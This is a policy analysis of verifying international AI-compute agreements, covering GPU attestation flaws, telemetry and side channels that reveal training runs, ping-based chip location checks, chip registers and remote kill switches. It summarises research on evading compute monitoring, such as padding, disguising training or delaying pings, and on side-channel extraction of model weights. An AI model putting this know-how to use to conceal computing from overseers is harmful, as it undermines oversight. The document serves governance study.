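Other researchers have attacked GPUs with Rowhammer, a technique that reads memory cells so rapidly that neighbouring bits flip. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* reports that the GPUBreach attack used Rowhammer to take over the host computer even with a standard hardware safeguard switched on. Another Rowhammer attack, GPUThor, defeated the error correction that Nvidia had recommended as a defence, according to *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026). GPUThor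 worked on workstation cards, so it is weaker evidence about data-centre chips.

An attacker can exploit a flaw in how clients use attestation without breaking the chip. Attestation verifies software but does not show which machine a client has reached. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks that divert a connection, so that the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. None of the seven methods the researchers tested for tying the check to the connection prevented this.

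### What an inspected state can rely on

An inspected state keeps its chips in its own building, so the physical attacks mostly help it deceive the inspector. They threaten the state's own secrets when someone else has physical access to the machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by the authorities. A state that imports servers should therefore examine the memory modules before installation and again after any visit by inspectors. It should also be reluctant to rely on a clean attestation check as grounds for sending its weights to a foreign-run cluster.

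Workload certificates have the same weakness. *PAL\*M* assumes that the Intel processor and the GPU work correctly, and it excludes memory interposers and swapped GPUs from the attacks it considers. CNAS had warned in 2024 that commercial security features do not usually protect against a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

Chuang and colleagues report that operators have begun to verify that a machine is in a known, secure location, or to accept only processors from an approved list. An inspector that did the same would have more reason to trust attestation reports, but the inspected state would have to reveal where the machines were.

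Baker and colleagues set out four challenges for verification through the chips themselves:

- System software needs a way to establish what code a chip ran and where the model and data were, even if the operator tried to disguise them.
- Engineers need a method for comparing a scan of a finished chip with its published design.
- Someone has to develop thoroughly examined, open-source designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing.
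- Makers of leading AI chips have to adopt those designs.

Solving the software problem would mainly help the inspector, and it would require deep access to the chip's programs and memory, which makes salted commitments more important. The inspected state would gain most from open designs and a way to check finished chips against them. It currently has neither. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's confidential-computing system as proprietary, highly complex and "difficult to inspect". Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with new built-in governance hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work on the hardware.

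## What usage logs and telemetry reveal about a workload

An attestation report identifies a chip and its firmware but not the program it is running, so an inspector enforcing a limit on AI training also needs a usage log. The simplest log would record how many hours each chip worked, and the most detailed would contain copies of the model. Even a simple log could support "compute accounting" (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). The inspected state keeps a register of its chips' activities, the inspector checks the entries, and the state then shows that it has too few chip-hours left for a prohibited training run.

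More detail makes the register easier to check, but it also gives a rival more to work with.

| Log entry | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|
| Chip-hours | How much computing the state does, and an upper limit on the size of any training run |
| Operation counts | The size of a training run and, roughly, of the model |
| Power and energy | When a run starts, pauses and ends |
| Memory in use | How large a model the chips may have loaded |
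| Traffic between chips | How the developer divides the model among chips and, in simple cases, its number of parameters |
| Kernels (the small programs that a GPU runs) | The dimensions of the model's layers, and any unusual techniques |
| Snapshots of weights | The model itself |

Traffic between chips can reveal a model's size. In the simplest form of large-scale training, every chip holds a full copy of the model, and after each step the chips combine their gradients (proposed corrections to the weights). With a common method, each chip sends about twice the size of its gradients. For a model with 7 billion parameters and two-byte gradients, that is about 28 gigabytes per step, so a rival that saw this figure could calculate the parameter count. Developers split larger models across many chips, which complicates the calculation.

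A log of kernels could also expose users' text. Some models, such as Kimi K3, have expert sub-networks, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites research that reconstructed users' text from a record of which experts had processed it.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence gathers power, memory and traffic data, but not GPU kernels or weights. An agent, a small program on each server, sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia publishes a full list of what the agent collects, including the product name, unique identifier and serial number of every GPU, and the server's name and public network address.

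The agent also regularly records each GPU's power draw, total energy, temperature and memory use. It counts the bytes that the GPU sends and receives over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, and over PCIe, which connects the GPU to the rest of the server. It records the share of time that the tensor cores, the circuits for matrix arithmetic, are active. Nvidia reports this share separately for integer, 16-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, so the readings show which number format the workload uses.

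Nvidia described the service as opt-in and customer-installed when it announced it in December 2025. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported the service's general release in May 2026. The service remains optional for most owners other than foreign neocloud providers.

The agent is read-only, so it cannot change a GPU's settings. Customers can read its open-source code and write sample output to their own disks to see what it would send. None of this limits what Nvidia can infer from the data once it has it. Nvidia also plans to collect anonymous fault data from all its customers to help predict failures.

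Customers and cloud providers have access to some of the same information. According to the release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, cloud providers can set up their own alerts about machines they rent out, and customers can request an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia, which might be useful to an inspector. Version 1.6 made all the service's data available through a public programming interface, so an intruder who stole a key with full access could download a customer's records without breaking into its data centre.

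### Estimating the size of a training run

A rival needs surprisingly little of this data to estimate the scale of a training run:

Operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a state trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and uses 40% of that capacity on average. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

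100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

A rival who knows a chip's product name can look up its peak speed. The only secret inputs to the calculation are the number of chips, their utilisation and the length of the run, none of which looks sensitive on its own. With Fleet Intelligence's records, a rival could closely approximate all three by counting the GPU identifiers, estimating utilisation from tensor-core activity, and checking how long that activity lasted.

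The result is about three times the threshold in a former US rule. From October 2023 to January 2025, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

The rival could then estimate the model's size. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to calculate how the weights should change. If the model has N parameters and the developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, the total is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². A total of 3.1 × 10^26 operations then implies about 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion tokens. If the developer actually used 100 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 720 billion parameters, so a fivefold error in the tokens-per-parameter ratio changes the size estimate by a factor of only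 about two. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters that process each token.

An energy total alone would give a much less certain answer. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied how much hidden computing an operator could do without drawing suspiciously more energy than its declared work might need. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator can change. An Nvidia A100 can also perform twice as many 8-bit integer operations per second as 16-bit ones.

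In the worst case calculated from measurements on A100s, an inspector using only the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy hid at least 41%. When the inspector also had information such as results from re-running the declared work under the same operating conditions, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

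This uncertainty hinders the inspector but gives the inspected state some privacy. A state that runs its chips normally gets less privacy, because a rival can assume typical energy use. The privacy would mostly disappear if the log also included tensor-core activity and number formats.

### Telling training from other work

A rival might also want to know whether chips are training a model or running a finished one for users (inference). Rahman and Tajdari tested whether they could tell from nine readings built into Nvidia GPUs, recorded once a second: power, temperature, two measures of utilisation, memory in use, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of GPU, and five-second recordings worked almost as well as 30-second ones. The tests included training runs on models of up to 70 billion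 parameters and servers with up to eight data-centre GPUs.

A rival may be able to infer secrets from these readings, which Rahman and Tajdari describe as privacy-preserving because the software doesn't access the weights, training data or hyperparameters. *Energon* (2025) used power and temperature readings available to an ordinary user of the machine to identify the family of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It identified the family correctly more than 89% of the time on average, and it classified hyperparameters with 100% accuracy. The tests used publicly available models, so they don't establish that the method would work on an unfamiliar secret design.

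Fleet Intelligence collects all nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. How much their method could reveal from these readings depends partly on how often the agent takes them.

A sensor outside the chip can also identify what kind of work the chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models not used to develop it. The 17 models had 4 billion to 21 billion parameters and ran on a single GPU. Training was easiest to recognise from the optimiser update, when the chip changes the model's weights at the end of each training step.

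A chip's supply current can also reveal finer distinctions, such as whether a model is reading prompts or writing answers. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a monitor only on recordings of permitted work and had it flag anything unfamiliar. When Kimpson left out recordings of the chip reading prompts, the monitor flagged every later period of prompt-reading. The test used a small model, with 168 million parameters. A rival with years of such recordings might learn how heavily people used a military assistant and whether its use rose before an operation.

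A whole data centre's power use can reveal training, because the chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this pattern and detected at least 96% of training runs that no one had tried to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Real equipment might blur the signal more than in the simulation.

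The timing of training steps could also reveal the batch size, the number of tokens processed in each step, which affects how efficiently a model learns. In the 100,000-chip example, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. If each step takes one second and the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the batch size is about 4 million tokens.

### Recovering a model's design, weights and text

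Researchers have extracted much more than the workload type, but mostly from small models or with access that an ordinary usage log would not provide.

Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, picked up radio signals from GPUs with an antenna hidden in a backpack. Their software identified the layers of unfamiliar neural networks with 97.6% accuracy and the layers' settings with 94.0%. The method worked up to six metres away and through a concrete wall. They tested it on five consumer GPUs and left large language models that run across several GPUs to future work. In a data centre, many chips would be emitting signals at once.

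Software on the same server can sometimes observe another program's traffic. *NVBleed* (2025) describes a spy program that measured congestion on an NVLink connection to work out which scientific application or AI model was running. The AI models were small and learned to recognise handwritten digits. Rahman and Tajdari summarise WAVE, a system that identified types of inference work from 24 detailed performance counters with 87% to 93% accuracy. Reading those counters increased the running time by 1,200% to 5,300%, which makes them impractical for continuous logging.

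Encrypting the traffic does not hide its size or timing. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) studied federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and exchange updates through a server. From the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets, an eavesdropper could identify the kind of neural network and whether it was learning from text, audio or video.

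In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues extracted weights from a two-layer image network by holding an electromagnetic probe over a small Nvidia chip as its tensor cores ran the network, taking 20 billion samples a second. In a more exploratory test, they detected, from one metre away and through glass, information leaking from a graphics card running a language model. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) used electromagnetic signals to extract users' prompts and the model's answers from small devices. The attack targeted the final calculation, in which the model scores every possible next token.

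| Study | Access needed | What it recovered | Scale of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings, once a second | Training or other work, 98.2% | Training of models up to 70 billion parameters |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on a GPU's power cables | Training, inference or non-AI work, 97% | Models up to 21 billion parameters on one GPU |
| *Energon* | Ordinary user account | Model family, over 89%; hyperparameters, 100% | Public transformers |
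| Xiao and colleagues | Antenna within six metres | Layers, 97.6%; their settings, 94.0% | Consumer GPUs |
| *NVBleed* | Program on the same server | Application or model in use | Small digit-recognition models |
| Horvath and colleagues | Probe directly above the chip | Weights | Two-layer image network |

Telemetry that works as agreed poses little risk of the attacks on weights, because readings taken once a second lack nearly all the detail that Horvath and colleagues used. The risk is greater if inspectors install fast sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector worked almost as well after they cut the recording rate by a factor of 256, to about 39,000 readings a second, so an inspected state could insist on a slower sensor without making the check much less effective.

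### Keeping the scale of a run secret

Suppose the state wants to comply with an agreement but keep a rival from learning that its training run used 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

The state could report only whether the run passed a threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, the rival would learn that the run was larger than that, but not whether it was three times larger or thirty. Frequent reports would undo much of this protection by revealing when the run passed the threshold. The example cluster performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day, so it would pass the threshold on day 29. A rival that knew the start and end dates could extend that pace over 90 days and calculate the total of 3.1 × 10^26. The state should therefore report once, after the run has finished.

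Averaging readings over longer periods hides some details of a workload, but not the total computation. In the data-centre simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, to detect the training rhythm. One-minute averages would hide the length of a step, and with it the batch size. *FLINT* (2026) inferred model designs from radio metadata on a 5G mobile network, but found that coarse communication statistics could not be used to distinguish modern model families. The total remains visible because 90 daily averages add up to the same 3.1 × 10^26 operations. One-second readings also hide little if the log includes several kinds of reading, as the results from Rahman and Tajdari show.

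Reporting one total for a whole site hides the size of a training run only if the site also runs other work. If the training run uses every chip, the site's total is the run's total. If the site has 300,000 equally busy chips and the run uses a third of them, the reported figure is 9.3 × 10^26, three times the run's own total. A rival who sees that figure learns only that no single run was larger. An inspector faces the same uncertainty, and may suspect that the other 200,000 chips were also training.

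Releasing the logs late doesn't change the number but makes it less useful. If the state released its logs a year late, the model would probably have lost much of its commercial value by the time a rival learned the scale of the run. But the inspector would learn of a violation a year late too, when the state might already have been using a prohibited model for months.

Padding would hide the run by giving idle chips dummy work. If all 100,000 chips ran at 40% utilisation throughout the year, the log would total 1.26 × 10^27 operations and the rival could not pick out the 90-day run from utilisation alone. If each chip and its supporting equipment drew 1 kilowatt, padding the other 275 days would use about 660 gigawatt-hours. The dummy work would also have to resemble training closely, which would alarm an honest inspector. Xiao and colleagues suggest running dummy models to mask radio signals,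 but warn that this could greatly slow the real work.

Disguising the training run itself also takes more time or computing. The four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. When tested on each method after training on the others, a detector still caught three of them at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an added rule that looked for the optimiser update. In the data-centre simulation, the most effective method was to vary the amount of work in each step. It hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but Kimpson and colleagues still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small-scale experiments, this method required 93% to 267% more computing to train a model equally well.

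Commitments offer the best protection against the rival's calculation. The state would keep the full log on site and release one salted commitment per site each day, including days when the chips were idle. The rival would receive 90 short values that looked random and would learn neither the number of chips nor their utilisation. Releasing one commitment per chip instead would reveal the size of the fleet, and releasing one per training run would reveal the dates of the runs. When a check was due, an agreed program could open the log inside the facility and release only whether the run had exceeded the limit. Baker and colleagues likewise propose that chips could record traces of their activity for confidential analysis, which might include replaying some of the logged work.

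Some of the software for this already exists. According to Nvidia (2026), the Fleet Intelligence agent has an offline mode that writes its data to local files. But a commitment only prevents later changes to the log, so the state could still commit to a false one. Rahman and Tajdari say reliable telemetry would need a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signatures from a key in the hardware, and secure start-up for the monitoring software. These additions would protect the inspector, but the state would still need to check that nobody had hidden messages in the readings.

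False alarms could force the state to disclose more than it had planned. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, monitors on ten thousand chips would raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour. A state that had to open part of its log after each one would soon have disclosed most of it. The agreed program would have to resolve most alarms on site, and the agreement would need to limit how many log entries an inspector could open.

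## Location verification and the exposure of sensitive computing sites

A usage log covers only the chips that report to it. A state could declare some chips broken, move them to a secret site and train a prohibited model there. Location checks make this harder, because the inspector can query each chip for evidence that it is still where the state declared it. But the checks also show the inspector, and anyone who breaks into the inspector's servers, where the state does its computing.

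### How the timing of a reply limits distance

The usual way to check a chip's location is ping-based verification, which times the chip's reply to a challenge. Brass and Aarne preferred this method to satellite positioning in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Satellite positioning is more precise, but an attacker can fake it with about $200 of equipment, and the signals may not reach chips inside a data centre.

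A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a challenge containing a nonce. The chip signs it and replies, and the landmark converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

d = v × t / 2

Here d is that distance, v is the signal's speed and t is the round-trip time. The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. Light in a vacuum covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply after 1 ms means the chip is at most 150 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to 100 km.

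A chip's owner can delay its reply to the landmark but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than light could carry it. If the chip is 400 km from the landmark, a reply by fibre takes at least 4 ms. The owner could delay it to 10 ms, which would show only that the chip is within 1,000 km, but could not shorten it to 1 ms. Added delay therefore makes the chip's position less certain but never makes the chip seem closer than it is.

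This is true only if the inspector assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Radio travels through air faster than light travels through fibre, so the same chip could reply by radio in 2.7 ms, and an inspector who assumed fibre would wrongly place it within 270 km. Using the vacuum speed prevents this error but makes the test harder for honest owners to pass, because ordinary internet traffic is slow and takes indirect routes. IAPS expected that chips in permitted places might fail to reply quickly enough in more than half of cases.

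### Accuracy with several landmarks

One landmark places the chip somewhere inside a circle. With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested this on rented GPUs, using public servers and measurement devices as landmarks. The table gives the smallest circle in each test. The reply times for the V100 and the Sofia machine are calculated from the distances.

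| Machine | Fastest reply | Limit in fibre | Limit in vacuum | False locations ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, with many landmarks nearby | 0.79 ms | 79 km | 119 km | All 11 |
| Nvidia V100, with fewer nearby | 3.0 ms | 298 km | 447 km | All 11 |
| GPU in Sofia, timed against 30 distant servers | 31.7 ms | 3,168 km | 4,750 km | 9, but not Reykjavik |

The overlapping circles placed the B200 within 44 km of the data centre its provider had named, and the V100 within 270 km. In the B200 test, one of the 169 devices reported a physically impossible time, probably because its registered location was wrong, and Alpay and Alpay discarded it. They timed the network connection to the machine that held the GPU, and nobody was trying to deceive them. The results are good evidence of how precisely an inspector could locate a cooperative data centre, but they don't show how well the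 method would detect deception.

IAPS gives a general accuracy range of about 10 to 1,000 km. The range is so wide because internet routes bear little relation to geography. One message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. The average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took 356 ms, slightly longer than the average to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul.

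### How an owner could cheat

Some systems try to correct for these detours. They learn how long messages usually take in each region and calculate the chip's most likely position, instead of an outer limit on its distance. That makes them more precise but also easier to fool. IAPS cites an experiment in which selective delays moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. An owner could also make a chip seem closer than it is by leasing a private fibre line, which is faster than the public internet. IAPS estimated that such a line would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month for the roughly 100 km between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland.

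An owner who extracts a chip's secret key can cheat even a location check based on the speed of light by putting the key in an ordinary computer near the landmark, which answers the challenges while the chip works somewhere else. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying each chip by its unique physical variations from manufacturing instead of a stored key. Many parts of the GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. The inspector records the results for each chip before its sale. Each later challenge contains a new number, or seed, that changes how the race runs, so the owner cannot replay an old answer.

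Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200s with two seeds and ten runs per seed. They matched a single new run to the right chip 98.8% of the time and reached 100% by taking the better match of two runs. They still have to test the method on larger fleets, on chips that have aged or changed temperature, and against someone trying to imitate a chip.

Timing is particularly difficult because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who made a run 1% faster would save 29 ms, enough to move the chip 2,900 km further away by fibre without delaying the reply. Alpay and Alpay also combine a fingerprint with location timing. Their fingerprint separated two GPUs perfectly, but the GPUs were different products, which made them easier to tell apart.

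Fingerprints would mainly benefit the inspector. For the inspected state, they create an identifier that it cannot replace, whereas a manufacturer could replace a key. Tee and Happel also suggest that inspectors keep some fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that cheats cannot prepare for them. The inspected state would then have to run unfamiliar foreign code on chips that hold its secrets. If it insisted on examining each program first, it would have time to prepare, which the inspector wanted to prevent.

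### The CSET study

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined whether location checks could help enforce US export controls. It judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, but not on confidentiality for the chips' owner.

Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's three authors, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating a chip electronically fell short on security.

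CSET prefers a central network of landmarks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. A single body would be responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after it had changed hands several times. That body could be the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET also recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Companies could choose their own method at first, and the government could impose one after a trial period.

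CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". Feldgoise and colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more smuggled chips per dollar than pings did. IAPS had estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The CSET comparison considered only cost and smuggled chips found. An inspected state would also have to consider what each method revealed about its own sites, and might prefer a different method as a result.

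CSET itself warns that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critique by the US think tank R Street Institute that draws on the CSET study, describes some of them. Some export-controlled chips lack the protected area that would hold the signing key. Signing in ordinary software is cheap but insecure, and signing in new hardware would not cover chips already in use, so CSET recommends a firmware update as a compromise. Chips can also lose their connection to the landmarks. Feldgoise adds that nobody can know how much smuggling the system would deter.

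R Street Institute argues that the system would give hackers two new targets. One is the set of landmark servers, of which CSET thinks the system would need 39 to 500, and the other is a new network path into the most protected part of each chip. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, replies that modern GPUs can already send signed reports about themselves to outside parties, so a software update would add no hardware vulnerability. New firmware can still introduce flaws, however. The reply is reasonable for chips that already use remote attestation over the internet, but it doesn't help a state whose chips have never had an outside connection.

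### What the checks reveal besides position

Like attestation reports, the signed replies let an observer count chips, but location checks also show how many are in each place. Regulators could use this to find large clusters and roughly estimate the size of the model in training, which IAPS lists as an advantage, but a rival could do the same.

The landmarks also need a network address to reach each chip, and that address gives a hacker a starting point for an attack. A state can hide its internal addresses behind a single gateway, but the gateway then becomes an obvious target.

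Repeated checks can reveal that chips have moved. If the fastest replies from 3,000 chips take 2 ms for a year and then suddenly take 6 ms, the state has probably moved them. A change in the network could have the same effect, so IAPS would treat the slowdown only as a reason to investigate. An investigation may be worse for the inspected state than the original suspicion, because it brings inspectors to the new site.

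A register that names buyers can expose organisations as well as places. IAPS suggests a chip register might hold each chip's identifier, its buyer, and the country or place where it operates. Many chips pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the user. Suppose a little-known trading company buys 4,000 chips, and location checks later place them all near a naval base. A rival with access to the register would learn that the navy had a new computing centre and that the company was buying for it, and could then look up the company's other purchases.

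### Why a register is a target list

An intelligence service can already find many data centres from satellite images, planning documents and company announcements. A central register would give it a complete list with little effort, including sites it had missed. The list would also be small enough to steal easily. At 36 bits per location, 1,000 sites would take 4.5 kilobytes, less than a page of formatted text.

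The US government already treats similar information as sensitive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that exporters must file shipment details electronically, and that the government withholds these filings from publication for commercial and national-security reasons. An international register would give a state's rivals comparable information about its computing.

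On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's cloud infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The Uptime Institute, which advises on data-centre reliability, counted the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

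The strikes knocked out two of the three groups of data centres that make up Amazon's cloud region in the Emirates. The resulting outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, 2026). In Bahrain, a drone damaged a data centre by landing nearby, without hitting it directly (Fortune, 2026). Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centres will attract more attention from adversaries who want to harm a rival.

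The Gulf strikes are strong evidence that a state at war will attack commercial computing sites. They are not evidence that chip tracking helps an attacker, because large commercial data centres are already hard to hide. A ping is also too imprecise to aim a weapon. The circle around the B200 has a radius of 79 km and covers about 19,600 square kilometres, so it supplies only about 15 of the 36 bits needed to pick out one 100-metre square on Earth's surface. An attacker would have to find the building within that circle by other means, which is much easier than searching a whole country. An attacker with access to a register of exact addresses would not need to search.

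How much a state stands to lose depends on the kind of site:

- **Military sites** could become targets for missiles or sabotage. A sudden transfer of chips to a regional headquarters could also give away preparations for an operation.
- **Intelligence sites** may depend on nobody knowing that they exist. Even a register entry with no address would confirm that an agency had bought chips, and the buyer's name could expose a front company.
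- **Air-gapped sites**, which have no connection to outside networks, would lose that isolation. A live ping needs a path in for the challenge and a path out for the reply, and the timing leaves no opportunity to carry either by hand.

If an agreement requires the state to declare its ordinary data centres, pings to those sites reveal little new to the inspector apart from the number of chips and their movements. The difficult cases are sites that a state would not declare to anyone.

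### A yes-or-no answer for a region

Many rules don't require a chip's precise position. IAPS separates checking whether a chip is outside a forbidden country from the harder problem of locating it. The inspector picks a landmark far enough from the forbidden territory and sets a time limit for the chip's reply. If the nearest forbidden border is 1,000 km from the landmark, any reply within 6.6 ms rules that territory out. An agreement could use the same test to confirm that chips had stayed in the country that declared them.

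The landmark would still record the exact response time, which gives a tighter limit on the chip's distance than the agreement requires. The inspected state can prevent this by adding delay. Suppose it routes all challenges through one gateway, a 1 ms round trip from the landmark. Two groups of chips are 60 km and 300 km beyond the gateway, so their replies return to it after at least 0.6 ms and 3 ms. If the gateway holds every reply until 4 ms after it forwarded the challenge, the landmark receives all of them after 5 ms. The inspector learns that every chip is within 750 km, which satisfies the rule, but cannot tell the two sites apart. The fixed delay also prevents a chip from hiding a message in the timing of its replies.

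This works only while the network is fast and steady enough to leave some time to spare. The agreement also has to fix the region in advance, because an inspector who could choose a new region for every question could halve the possible area each time. Five questions would narrow a country of 500,000 square kilometres to an area smaller than the B200's circle.

### Who runs the landmarks

If the inspected state ran the landmarks itself, it could release only the yes-or-no answers and delete the timings. But the inspector would have little reason to believe the answers, because a landmark can report a false time. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved a computer's apparent position by about 700 km.

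If the inspector runs the landmarks, it can collect every timing for years. It will also want landmarks close to the chips, where they are most accurate. These would be on the inspected state's territory, and IAPS warns that that state's agents could tamper with them there.

A neutral operator, such as the third party that CSET recommends for export controls, would help with both problems. It could sign each answer, withhold the timings from the inspector and delete them on a schedule agreed by both sides. But its servers would hold the same information that made the register dangerous, and several intelligence services would have a reason to break into them. The gateway delay protects the state better here, because the operator never receives the precise timings.

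### Inspections in place of pings

On-site inspections suit air-gapped sites because they need no network connection. The CAIS Action Fund points out that the proposed US Chip Security Act would allow periodic on-site audits for this reason. Avellar and Grunewald rate inspections as highly effective but invasive. In their version, the company supplies serial numbers, a plan of the facility or its racks, and its shipping records before the visit. Inspectors then check a random sample of chips. They would learn much more about the site than they could from pings, including its layout.

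An owner can still deceive an inspector. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment that had already gone to China. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and check the stickers for tampering.

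Video inspections don't require foreign officials to enter the building, but an owner can stage them or use AI to generate the footage. The recording also shows the interior of the site to whoever holds it.

Inspectors could instead ask the state to bring the chips to them. Avellar and Grunewald propose choosing chips at random and requiring their return at short notice. Under a treaty, the state could deliver the chosen chips to a neutral building within, say, 48 hours, so the inspector would never see where they came from. A generous deadline would reveal almost nothing about the location. Returning the chips would show that the state still had them, but not how it had used them. The state would also have to check each chip for tampering before reinstalling it. Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly effective, but CSET found mail-in inspections insufficiently secure.

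Another design avoids absolute positions. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly check that their neighbours are still present, so that an owner could not remove a few without the others detecting it. The inspector learns that the machines are together but not where they are. To cheat, the owner would have to move the whole group. A state could accept one inspection when it installed the machines and then rely on these local checks, provided it could make it implausible that an entire data centre could be moved in secret.

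### Exempt zones and delayed reports

A state could also ask to exempt its most sensitive sites from the system. If the agreement listed those sites by address, the list would show where the state's most valuable targets were. Exempting a large area, such as a province, would reveal less. Exempting a fixed number of chips would reveal less still, because the state could register 5,000 chips as exempt without saying where they were or which agency used them. The inspector could not see what those chips were doing, so the number would need to be too small for a prohibited training run.

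If the state released its location records six months late, a rival could not use them to follow a deployment as it happened. A salted commitment to each day's records would stop the state from rewriting them before release. But a data centre stays in the same place for decades, so a six-month-old address is as useful to an attacker as a new one, and the state has to withhold the location itself.

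## Remote disablement as a weapon, and designs that rule it out

If the chips in a data centre need a foreign government's permission to work, that government can disable them by withholding permission. An enemy that knows only the data centre's location would have to damage it to stop the chips working.

Emergency shutdown systems are common in industry. Refineries and chemical plants use them to halt a process when conditions become hazardous (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, *AI Kill Switches*, 2026). A plant's owner installs such a system to protect its own site, whereas an inspected state that accepted remote disablement would let someone else, possibly a rival, control the shutdown.

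### Ways to stop a chip from a distance

| Method | Trigger | Speed | Network link | Warning to the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Someone sends a signed "off" message | Seconds | Needed at that moment | None |
| Licence refused | The authority stops signing renewals | Days or weeks | Not needed | The first refused renewal |
| Firmware update withheld | The current version expires with no successor | Up to the version's lifetime | Not needed | A missing update |
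| Firmware update poisoned | The host installs harmful code | Minutes, or on a preset date | Not needed | Perhaps none |
| Geofence | The chip fails a location check | At the next check | Needed for every check | A failed check, at best |

A direct command is the fastest way to disable chips, but it works only on chips that can receive it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, rejects this method because a command can't reliably reach shielded, offline chips in unknown places. It would therefore disable the chips in a compliant state's declared, connected data centres but not a smuggler's chips.

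An operating licence avoids this problem because the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a simple version:

1. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this particular chip, has a higher number than any licence it has already used, and carries the regulator's signature.
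3. It records the number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the licence's allowance to a meter.
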